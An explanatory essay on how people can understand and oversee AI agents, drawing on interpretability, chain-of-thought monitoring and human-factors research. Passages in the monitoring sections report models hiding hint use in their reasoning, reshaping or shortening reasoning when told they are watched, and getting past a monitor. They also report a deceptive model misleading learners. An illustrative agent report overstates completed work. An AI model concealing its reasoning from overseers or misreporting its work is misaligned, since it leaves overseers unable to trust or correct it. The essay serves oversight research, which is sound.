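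The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the line it preferred with lines it rated worse. They computed a vector v, mostly zeros, for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and a worse one. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

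Suppose the network had only two activations, with values (3, 1) and then (4, 2) along the preferred line, and (1, 1) and then (2, 5) along the worse one. The vector (1, 0) qualifies because 3 ≥ 1 and 4 ≥ 2. The vector (0, 1) does not, because 2 is less than 5.

Many of the resulting vectors stood for ideas that people already have, or applied to a single position. To filter them, the researchers first tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected positions that illustrated it and found an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full program in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more this way than when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

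The researchers then tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857. A concept passed only if directions taken from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than directions taken from human games. This test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts survived both filters. Because the test compares only games, an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play could still count as new.

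The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a study of four grandmasters who hold or have held a world championship title: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never labelled the concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

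| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the rises and falls imply at least 0.3 if each concept is one observation. The gain would still be significant. A cruder test gives weaker evidence. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time (56/1,024).

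The bigger weakness is that the grandmasters had no control group, whereas the AI students were compared with others trained on random positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves, but think players this strong do so anyway. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. On the other hand, the scoring may have hidden some learning, because after studying, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. The researchers call the result a proof of concept. It is decent evidence that experts can learn something from AlphaZero's examples, but weak evidence that they learned the particular concepts.

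One pair of puzzles shows why a list of corrected facts wouldn't have been enough. In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king weak enough for White to sacrifice the queen in a later line. The grandmaster called the move "clever". A fact about the pawn is enough to explain this move.

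But in another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later offers a pawn from in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, though no one had put the concept into words. Teaching by example suited people who had spent years learning chess from puzzles, and the researchers say other learners may need other methods.

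### Giving the concept a name

Schut and colleagues note that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) therefore proposes new words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people lack. The paper argues that new words also guard against wishful thinking. If researchers find something in a network that tracks sentiment and label it "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it works like human sentiment.

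Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word with an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The researchers write prompts that contain the new word, pair each prompt with a preferred and a rejected reply, and adjust the word's embedding until the model favours the preferred replies. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves as before unless someone uses the word.

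In one experiment, Google's open-weight model Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It mostly guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number. Guessing each number with equal probability gives a 69% chance after ten guesses. The researchers trained a word on pairs of replies in which the preferred reply differed from earlier ones. Gemma's guesses were much more varied when the prompt included the word.

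That word taught Gemma a human concept. To learn one of Gemma's concepts, the researchers had it score its own replies and trained a word for "good" on the difference between its best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When they asked for one that was extremely "not good", it refused, saying it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma gave the two kinds of reply average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The difference is small, but the word did reveal a preference that nobody had described to Gemma.

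Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, and reply that models with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. They accept more of a second objection, that existing words are enough, because a long description might capture any concept. But they argue that people can't easily use or combine long descriptions, just as they would struggle to talk about houses if they had to describe one at every mention. On this view, new words mainly save effort rather than express ideas that existing words can't.

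A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), measured how well such words work. On a small version of Gemma, the researchers trained words for seven behaviours, including flattery, short replies and wrong answers. On average, using a word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the behaviour in the training examples.

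They then asked Gemma what the words meant. It described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", even though its training had included no definition. To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into prompts in place of the words and measured whether the behaviour followed. Full descriptions, which a stronger model condensed from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. The first one-word synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

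Some of the synonyms had the intended meaning only for models. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers was "lack". People would hardly understand a request for "a lack answer", but it cut Gemma's average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to four. An ordinary English word can therefore have a meaning for models that users would not guess. If the shop's agent used "duplicate" with a meaning like that, the user would have no reason to ask about it.

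Most of these behaviours already had names, which is why the researchers could check the results. One exception was giving replies that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference reply. Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time with the new word for this behaviour, and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. A person can use the word to request these replies without understanding what makes them probable. Training a word requires access to the model's embeddings, so for now the method is for researchers and developers rather than someone like the shop's user.

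### A model that teaches

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which a language model helps a person understand it over a long conversation. It offers explanations that the person hasn't asked for and maintains a mental model of what the person knows and finds confusing. The paper contrasts this with "inspective" methods, which open up a model and examine its parts.

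One of their hypothetical examples is a chess tutor built on a language model. If it found that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, it would introduce one new idea through puzzles the player can solve with some help, and the player could ask questions. The grandmasters couldn't ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggest that a future study let them try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

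In the shop, an agent with the forty-detail grouping could start from households, which the user understands, and show a few pairs of records where its groups differ from the households. It could then ask the user to predict how it would group the next pair. Correct predictions would be better evidence of learning than the user's feeling of understanding.

Kim and colleagues state the main limits of their approach. It relies on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one could mislead the learner. It is also incomplete, since a conversation can miss important behaviour that an exhaustive examination of the model's internals might find. They therefore think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They also suggest combining the two approaches, with researchers altering a model's internals while it explains the effects. A deceptive model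 would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers can see.

The paper reports no experiment, and the idea is hard to test because the learner's replies shape the lesson, so no two conversations are alike. A cooperative model would also need an accurate idea of what the person knows, and the evidence that models can track this is mixed. A tutor could also become a human simulator. If developers reward it whenever learners feel that they understand, it may learn to teach whatever people find easiest to believe.

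### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models already write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. If it reflects how the model reaches its decisions, the user can read part of the agent's mental model directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls this a unique opportunity for AI safety, though an imperfect and possibly fragile one.

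The text has to be readable and include the steps that matter. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores these two qualities separately, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the user could follow the text. Coverage measures whether someone with the user's expertise could reach the same answer from it without adding any substantial step. Reasoning in a language the user can't read could therefore get full marks for coverage.

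Text can score well on both and still have little to do with the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for faithful reasoning. The text must determine the answer, it must contain everything in the prompt that affects the answer, and the model must use it. In the paper's example of failure, the model changes its answer to match a misleading hint in the prompt, but its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. In the shop, an old note that reads "17 is 58" could lead the agent to merge the records, while its reasoning cites only the shared email address.

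Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changes (reviewed in *Lie to Me*, 2026). Results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models by Young, who found faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

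Part of the spread comes from the measurement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive the results are to the classifier that scores them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that reasoning that doesn't mention an influential cue may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. That distinction matters for fixing the model, but the shop's user would be misled about the merge either way.

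Reasoning models also sometimes write illegible chains of thought, according to a 2025 paper by Jose cited in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026). A newer concern is that models can increasingly control what their reasoning reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated models' lack of control as reassuring.

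Later models have much more control over their reasoning. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions to change their reasoning, for example on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a Financial Express news report on the tests. When testers told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, it sometimes wrote much less. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no reasoning text.

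A model that can alter its reasoning on request may not do so in ordinary work. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But reasoning text is weaker evidence about a model's decisions if the model can reshape it, even when the text looks reassuring.

OpenAI expects models to keep getting harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines two abilities that could make reasoning text less informative. One is working things out without writing them down, which improves with better base models and some changes in architecture. The other is controlling what the reasoning text says, which can improve with reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good results,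 and with training on text from other models. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability.

Training might also push the other way. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning that has high mutual information with the model's output, meaning that reading the reasoning greatly reduces uncertainty about the output. This stage improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become less informative, in one case because training had compressed it and in another because the model had learned to get past a monitor. It also made unsafe replies easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded. In principle, though, a private code could be just as informative about the output, so developers would still have to check that people can read the reasoning.

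## Practices that keep the user's model current

Even a readable and faithful chain of thought would not keep the shop's user up to date, because an agent writes far more in a night than the user would read. More practical methods convey less, so they depend on choosing the right information and presenting it while the user can still act on it. They also have to let the user give the agent information it lacks, such as what happened on the accountant's phone call and the salespeople's names.

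### Planning together

When a user and an agent plan together, the agent writes out the steps it intends to take and the user changes them before work starts. The plan shows how the agent has interpreted the request, and the user's edits supply some of what the request left out. The web agent Magentic-UI works this way. According to *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user can also ask for a new plan, and if the plan later stops working, the agent proposes a revision and waits for approval again.

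Twelve people each tried the system for an hour. Seven used the plan to add their own preferences, but three were disappointed when the agent didn't incorporate their changes. Editing the plan therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's model changes.

The researchers also had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test of general assistant skills. They gave this simulated user extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person. With its help, the agent answered 51.9% of the questions correctly, up from 30.3% alone, and the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But when the agent had no final answer, which happened in 18% of tasks, the simulated user supplied one. Those answers could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 points gained. The test shows that an informed user helps, but not how much of the gain comes from planning.

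Plans are quick to read, which may partly explain why users reject far more plans than single commands. But plans can be too short to reveal much. On three of the study's four benchmarks, the median plan had two steps. In the shop, the plan "merge the duplicates, then prepare the statements" would leave out the only choice that mattered, which is what counts as a customer.

Plans also change during the work. In an early study for *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate a computer through its screen, participants struggled to keep track of these changes. Plover therefore labels each plan as draft, proposed or locked, and keeps proposed revisions separate from the current plan. It also shows a short summary of how the agent has interpreted the user's intent.

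In *Slow AI* (2025), the experienced usability consultant Jakob Nielsen recommends that the user and agent agree on a "run contract" as well as the steps. It sets out how long the work should take, the most it may cost, what "done" means and what the agent will not do. For the shop, the contract could define "done" as one statement per tax number and bar the agent from sending anything. Nielsen adds that while waiting for the user to review the contract, the agent should start on work it can undo. The article offers no data on whether such contracts work.

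### Question loops in a scientific team

An agent can also ask the user to make choices that a plan would hide. The scientific team that Lindley and colleagues studied was small and scattered, and analysed large biological datasets under regulatory constraints. Between March and June 2026, the researchers interviewed four members, observed five working sessions and read some of the team's chats with its AI tools.

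The team used what Lindley and colleagues call question loops. Before an analysis, the agent asked structured questions one at a time about things like the hypothesis, measures and analytical choices. When learning together, the members gathered around one session, debated the options and agreed on an answer. This is how they found that three members had three different answers to one question. If one of them had briefed the agent alone, it would presumably have worked from that member's answer, and the others might have learned of the disagreement only from the results.

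The answers helped the team write a specification, a text file containing the research questions, constraints, terms and decisions so far. Both the agent and the other members could read it. The team described its routine as "plan, question, question, final plan, then go on". Members said they ended up with a common language and a clearer idea of which questions mattered.

The loops preserved little of the discussion behind the answers. The software was designed for one person at the keyboard, so the others commented aloud, and not all of their disagreements, changes of framing and side decisions reached the prompt, the specification or the agent's context. For example, after the question with three answers, a file could record the final choice without showing that two members had first preferred something else, or why they gave way.

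The team also kept a shared store of slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work. It didn't highlight what had changed, members didn't always check it, and agents didn't reliably bring up relevant material from it. When one specialist passed the agent's code or analysis to another, the files often showed what the agent had done but not the reasons the next person needed.

Question loops take up several people's time at once, and Lindley and colleagues did not compare the team with one that worked without the loops. The case shows that the loops can expose hidden disagreement, but not that they lead to better analyses.

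Two participants in the *Magentic-UI* study wanted the agent to ask several questions during one interruption instead of spreading them out. An agent can do this and still ask one question at a time, as long as it asks them all in one sitting. In the shop, the agent could ask its questions one after another before the user goes to bed. If it asked "What makes two records the same customer?", the user might realize they had never decided.

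Lindley and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers based on this case and their two others. Systems should help people and agents judge whether a stored goal or decision still holds, show who knows what and who must verify it, and preserve uncertainty and useful disagreement. To keep that understanding up to date, they should record reasons selectively, make clarification and feedback part of the work, and maintain the team's conventions. They should also show people only the status changes that affect them, and prompt them to compare their understanding before actions that are hard to reverse. The researchers have not yet tested these recommendations.

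### Instruction files

Answers to an agent's questions help with later tasks only if the agent can find them again. One place to keep them is an instruction file such as AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 open-source projects include.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents complete programming tasks. They used four combinations of coding agent and language model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. The agents attempted 300 established tasks from popular projects and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such files. The researchers compared runs with no file, with an agent-generated file and, for the new tasks, with the developers' own file.

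| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by an agent | 300 established | −0.5% (p = 0.87) | +20% |
| Written by an agent | 138 new | −2% (p = 0.37) | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new | +2.4% (p = 0.21) | about +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The files did change how the agents worked. For example, agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which raised the cost. Most of the generated files included an overview of the project, but agents with an instruction file did not reach the relevant code in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to leave out generated files for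 now and to write down only requirements that the project doesn't already document.

The shop's "region" column would be such a requirement. The sentence "The region column holds salespeople's names, so don't correct it" is short and gives the agent a fact it can't find elsewhere. The experiment wasn't designed to measure the value of such sentences. Every new task came with a detailed description of the expected behaviour, and automatic tests graded the result, so the agents seldom needed to know an unwritten preference. The tasks were also all in Python, which the models know well, and the models date from late 2025.

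Other evidence is mixed. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions a study in which instruction files saved time and tokens, but notes that the study didn't control for how the agent received the file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which grades the evidence for various practices, lists the work of Gloaguen and colleagues as a null or conflicting result. It recommends maintaining instruction files as carefully as configuration settings, and acknowledges that one of its author's own guide files gave three inconsistent counts of the same library. For the user, the main burden is probably this maintenance.

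### Progress reports and questions during the work

An update like "Processed 600 records" may show a user returning to a running agent that it is busy, but not whether it is doing the right thing. Nielsen instead recommends "conceptual breadcrumbs", updates that report findings and decisions. The shop's agent could write, "Nine pairs share an email address but have different tax numbers, so I'm keeping them separate." A user who disagreed could say so before the agent built on that choice. Updates still have to be selective. In the cooking-game experiment described earlier, an assistant that reported every completed step did worse than one that sent no messages.

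Questions interrupt people more than reports do. Nielsen would have the agent notify the user immediately only when it cannot continue without an answer. If it can proceed on a reasonable assumption, it should do so, ask when the user next opens the program, and revise the work if necessary. The shop's agent could merge records overnight using its own definition of a customer, provided it can undo the merges, but it should wait for an answer before sending statements.

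Whether people welcome an interruption depends on what it is about. Five of the twelve *Magentic-UI* participants wanted more clarifying questions when a task was vague. Six thought the agent didn't need their approval to put an item in a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves.

An agent can also pause whenever it makes a choice that matters. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, an agent for Microsoft Excel that stops when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It doesn't stop for smaller operations, because participants in an earlier study found too many steps tiresome. At each stop, the user sees what the agent did and why, and can ask a question or correct that step alone.

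Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, used Pista for one task and an ordinary agent for another. The ordinary agent made all its changes and then summarized them. Afterwards, participants explained what the agent had done and why. Their explanations contained an average of 4.38 relevant statements with Pista and 2.94 with the ordinary agent (p = 0.015). However, they completed only slightly more of the subtasks with Pista (53%) than with the ordinary agent (50%).

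The study measured understanding only roughly, by counting how much people could say about the work. Participants had also just read Pista's explanations, so some of the gain may be recall. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that meaningful oversight requires taking part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that improving the final review is not enough. That may be right for a 15-minute task, but the shop's agent works overnight, so its user would have to stay up to take part.

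### A log of decisions

A user who can't be present can still read the agent's decisions later if the agent writes them down with its reasons. An entry in the shop's log might read:

> The request doesn't define "customer", so I treated each tax number as one customer. I rejected matching by email address because nine pairs share an address but have different tax numbers. This choice affects 205 of the 212 merges.

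The log also protects the agent's reasons from compaction, and it records the rejected alternative, which a list of changes would leave out.

Reading the entries takes more effort than writing them. At the 30 decisions an hour assumed in the earlier toy calculation, an eight-hour night would produce 240 entries. The agent can shorten the log by recording a rule once, with the number of records it affects, and can put the most consequential choices first. Lindley and colleagues recommend keeping the reasons without which a decision would be hard to assess, rather than trying to record every exchange.

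The evidence for decision logs is indirect. All three teams that Lindley and colleagues studied lost the reasons behind decisions and had trouble as a result. In the researchers' own repository, some agents added passages with links to entries in a ledger. The researchers did not compare work with and without such a ledger.

*Magentic-UI* describes another way to keep decisions. After a task, the agent can turn the whole run, including the user's corrections, into a plan the user can edit and reuse. The shop could reuse such a plan the following month. The user study didn't test this feature.

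### Reports for someone who saw none of the work

After an agent works overnight, the user may have forgotten part of their own request as well as missed the agent's work. Nielsen describes returning to a finished research task after a day of other work and struggling to remember its original aim. Nielsen recommends including in a report the original request, the main decisions, the current state and what will happen if the user does nothing.

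Here is a bad report on the customer list:

> The cleanup is complete! I reviewed every record in the customer list, merged 212 duplicates and linked 9 pairs, resolving all the conflicts I found. The list is now accurate and ready for statements.

A better one might read:

> You asked me to clean up the customer list so that each customer gets one statement. The list is ready for you to check, and I haven't sent any statements. I treated each tax number as one customer. If you count customers differently, I need to know before the statements go out, because most of the merges depend on this. You may have expected me to merge records 17 and 58, which share an email address, but their tax numbers differ and the software won't merge such records. I linked them instead, as I did with eight other pairs, and each linked record will get its own statement. I merged 212 duplicates. Seven of those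 had no tax number, so I matched them by postal address and may have combined two people who live together. It would help if you checked those seven first, and I can undo any merge. About 40 entries under "region" are people's names. I don't know why, so I left them alone. I have a manager login, which I didn't use. The attached log gives the reason for every change.

The user learns from the first report that the agent has finished and roughly how much it changed. The table shows how each report handles the other differences between the user's mental model and the agent's.

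| Difference | First report | Second report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a customer | Hides the agent's definition | States it and invites a correction |
| Why records 17 and 58 are still separate | Doesn't identify them or give a reason | Gives the reason and the result |
| Lodgers who may now share a record | Hides the risk behind "accurate" | Points to the seven doubtful merges |
| What the names under "region" mean | Doesn't mention them | Gives the user a reason to explain |
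| The agent's manager login | Doesn't mention it | Discloses it |
| The accountant's idea of one statement per household | Gives the user no reason to bring it up | May remind the user, who can then tell the agent |

The second report has 174 words and the first has 34, so the second takes about 35 seconds longer to read at the speed used earlier. The extra time is worth it to avoid a mistaken merge by hand.

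The sentence about tax numbers is the most useful one, and an agent could write it without ever having thought of households. The agent only has to state the rule it followed, which is easier than anticipating the user's objection. The rest of the report is harder to write. The agent needs a reasonable model of what the user knows to mention that the user may have expected a merge, and it can single out the seven doubtful merges only if it recorded how it made them.

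### Layers, follow-up questions and quizzes

A short report can link to more detail for users who want it. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that shows an agent's run in several layers, from a timeline of its activities down to the commands it ran. Eight people answered questions about two runs, using AgentGUI for one and an existing display for the other. With AgentGUI, they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the existing display. Without one person's score of 50%, accuracy with the existing display would have been about 84%.

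The participants knew what to look for because the researchers had written the questions and included hints about where to look. A user with a finished customer list has to think of the questions first. All eight people in Sabouri and colleagues' early study wanted a "second pair of eyes" to point out what they should check. Pista therefore suggests questions to ask at each step, but at most about half of its users tried them.

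People also don't always open the details when mistakes are costly. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let students choose between a brief and a detailed explanation of a computer's advice. The students chose the detailed one on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult, but raising the stakes made no difference. Letting them choose did not improve their decisions. The agent should therefore put a serious doubt, such as the one about the lodgers, in the short report and not only in the log.

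Bansal and colleagues argue that a user and an agent need to verify that they understand each other, as well as exchange information. One way is for the agent to test the user, and the novice programmers described earlier benefited from having to explain an AI's code before using it. The AgentGUI study used its questions to compare two displays, so it doesn't show that a quiz improves anyone's work.

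A long quiz would be hard to justify for most tasks, since ten questions would take 15 minutes at AgentGUI's 90 seconds per question. One well-chosen question may be enough before an action that is hard to undo. Before sending statements, the shop's agent could ask, "How many statements do you expect to go to the email address that records 17 and 58 share?" If the user says one, the agent has found the misunderstanding. Longer tests make more sense when someone has to maintain the result for years and cognitive debt is a concern. An agent that models what its user already knows could choose better questions.

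### Overload and false confidence

The practices above all give the user more to read or answer, so they could overload the user. Human-factors researchers have studied a version of this problem in experiments on "automation transparency", which vary how much a machine reveals about its advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes a common scheme with three levels: what the machine intends or proposes, why, and what it expects to happen. In the shop, these would be "I'll link records 17 and 58", "because their tax numbers differ" and "so each will get its own statement".

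*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments and finds that transparency had a promising effect on people's performance and situation awareness. The effect came without extra mental workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task and with how well the display integrated the information. About half of the experiments had a military setting.

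*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports a later experiment in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A computer recommended one and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the computer gave to factors such as fuel. For the other half, it also showed how the computer had calculated each vehicle's scores and how it predicted conditions such as rain would affect them. With the fuller display, participants were better at telling good advice from bad, decided faster and reported a lower workload. Showing them the computer's confidence in its recommendation made no overall difference.

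The benefit does not appear every time. In the 2025 experiments on choosing a level of detail, the fuller display made people faster but no more accurate, though the same group's combined analysis of its experiments found that accuracy improved.

These results suggest that extra information doesn't have to overload people when all of it is relevant to the decision they are making. They are much weaker evidence about a night of agent work with hundreds of decisions, most of which the user doesn't need to know about. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, nine of the twelve participants found the agent's record of its work verbose, repetitive or hard to connect to anything meaningful.

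False confidence is harder to avoid, because an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in two of their earlier experiments, fuller displays made people more inclined to agree with the machine. Participants improved more at accepting correct advice than at rejecting incorrect advice. They also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people worse at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. One Pista user said they trusted it more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

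Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a review screen that made people more confident in wrong answers, which suggests one way this happens. The screen put a green tick beside each requirement marked as met in the agent's own record, even if the record was wrong. The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the confidence. Many participants also repeated the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the screens.

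The content of an explanation can affect how many of an agent's errors people catch. In an earlier study, the same researchers had twelve people review finished work in three formats. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers from a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% from a short text with links to evidence, and 65% from a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The list also took the longest to review. Participants especially praised the assumptions. They also wanted to see what the agent had looked for and failed to find, and one said that the other two formats gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any".

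The second report on the customer list follows this advice by stating the agent's definition of a customer, the seven merges it was unsure about, and its ignorance about the "region" column. But an agent can report only the doubts it has, so neither report would reveal merges that the database had silently undone.

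## Checking results without following the work

The shop's user could count the records to find out how many merges the database undid. Suppose the list had 1,000 records at bedtime. Each merge turns two records into one, so 212 merges should leave 788. If the user counts 828 in the morning, they know that 40 merges didn't hold, without reading the log or understanding why the agent merged anything.

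Checks like this support a serious argument that people and agents don't need a shared model. If a user can tell whether a result is right without knowing how the agent reached it, the agent's reasons matter much less. Checking a result is often far easier than producing it. Someone factoring 8,633 may try 23 prime numbers before reaching 89, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Human teams also manage without every member knowing everything.

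### Who knows what

In the 1980s, the social psychologist Daniel Wegner described how couples and teams divide what they remember. One partner may keep track of the bills and the other of relatives' birthdays, and each needs to know only that the other is doing so. He called this transactive memory, meaning everything the members know plus their knowledge of who knows what.

The arrangement works, but people can easily disrupt it. In a 1995 experiment by Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote, groups that trained together to assemble radios later made fewer errors than groups whose members trained separately. Wegner and two colleagues found in 1991 that dating couples remembered more than pairs of strangers when each pair could divide the material as it liked. When the researchers told each person which topics to remember, the strangers remembered more than the couples.

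Teams perform better when their members understand the task similarly. According to *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, the benefit comes from being able to predict what teammates will need and do, which doesn't require knowing all that they know. The review also cites work by Jens Rasmussen suggesting that people keep several models of the same system and use whichever is detailed enough for the job.

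In the shop, the user would need to know that the agent has looked at the tax numbers, but not the numbers themselves. The agent would need to know that questions about odd columns should go to the user. This division of knowledge is harder to maintain with an agent than with a person. A spouse who looks after the bills will still know about them next month, while an agent may lose an instruction at the next compaction, and a developer's update may change what it does well.

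A reliable checker can make up for not knowing one's partner. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a workshop where participants finished formalizing the prime number theorem, a result about how common primes are among large numbers. They used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks mathematicians value it most because it lets them work with people they have never met. They don't have to judge a stranger's skill, because Lean rejects a faulty step no matter who wrote it.

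### Seventeen million lines

People could check the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis before they could follow it. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function. This function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers s, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2, which implies that prime numbers occur about as evenly as they can.

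Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November after finding it with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. Even if people could read code as fast as prose, those lines would take about 18,000 hours, or nine working years. Alpöge didn't understand all of it either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he acknowledged not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that his account of them "might make zero sense". (His remark that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, which many newspapers repeated, was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).)

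The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. They wrote in a joint statement, reprinted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), that the proof met four conditions: the theorem is stated correctly, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. One of them rebuilt it on an isolated computer and got a 61.5-billion-byte file identical to the original, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

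On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of the proof code of about 76,000 lines, which Claude had rewritten under their direction. IT之家 reported in *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while the short version takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer. Many more people can therefore repeat the check. When the short version appeared, no mathematician had read even that from beginning to end.

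### What a reader still has to understand

A reader who wants to know whether the hypothesis is true needs to understand the theorem's statement, the definitions in it, and what the checker guarantees. They can skip the rest, including how Claude found the argument, what it tried first, and the many thousands of intermediate results.

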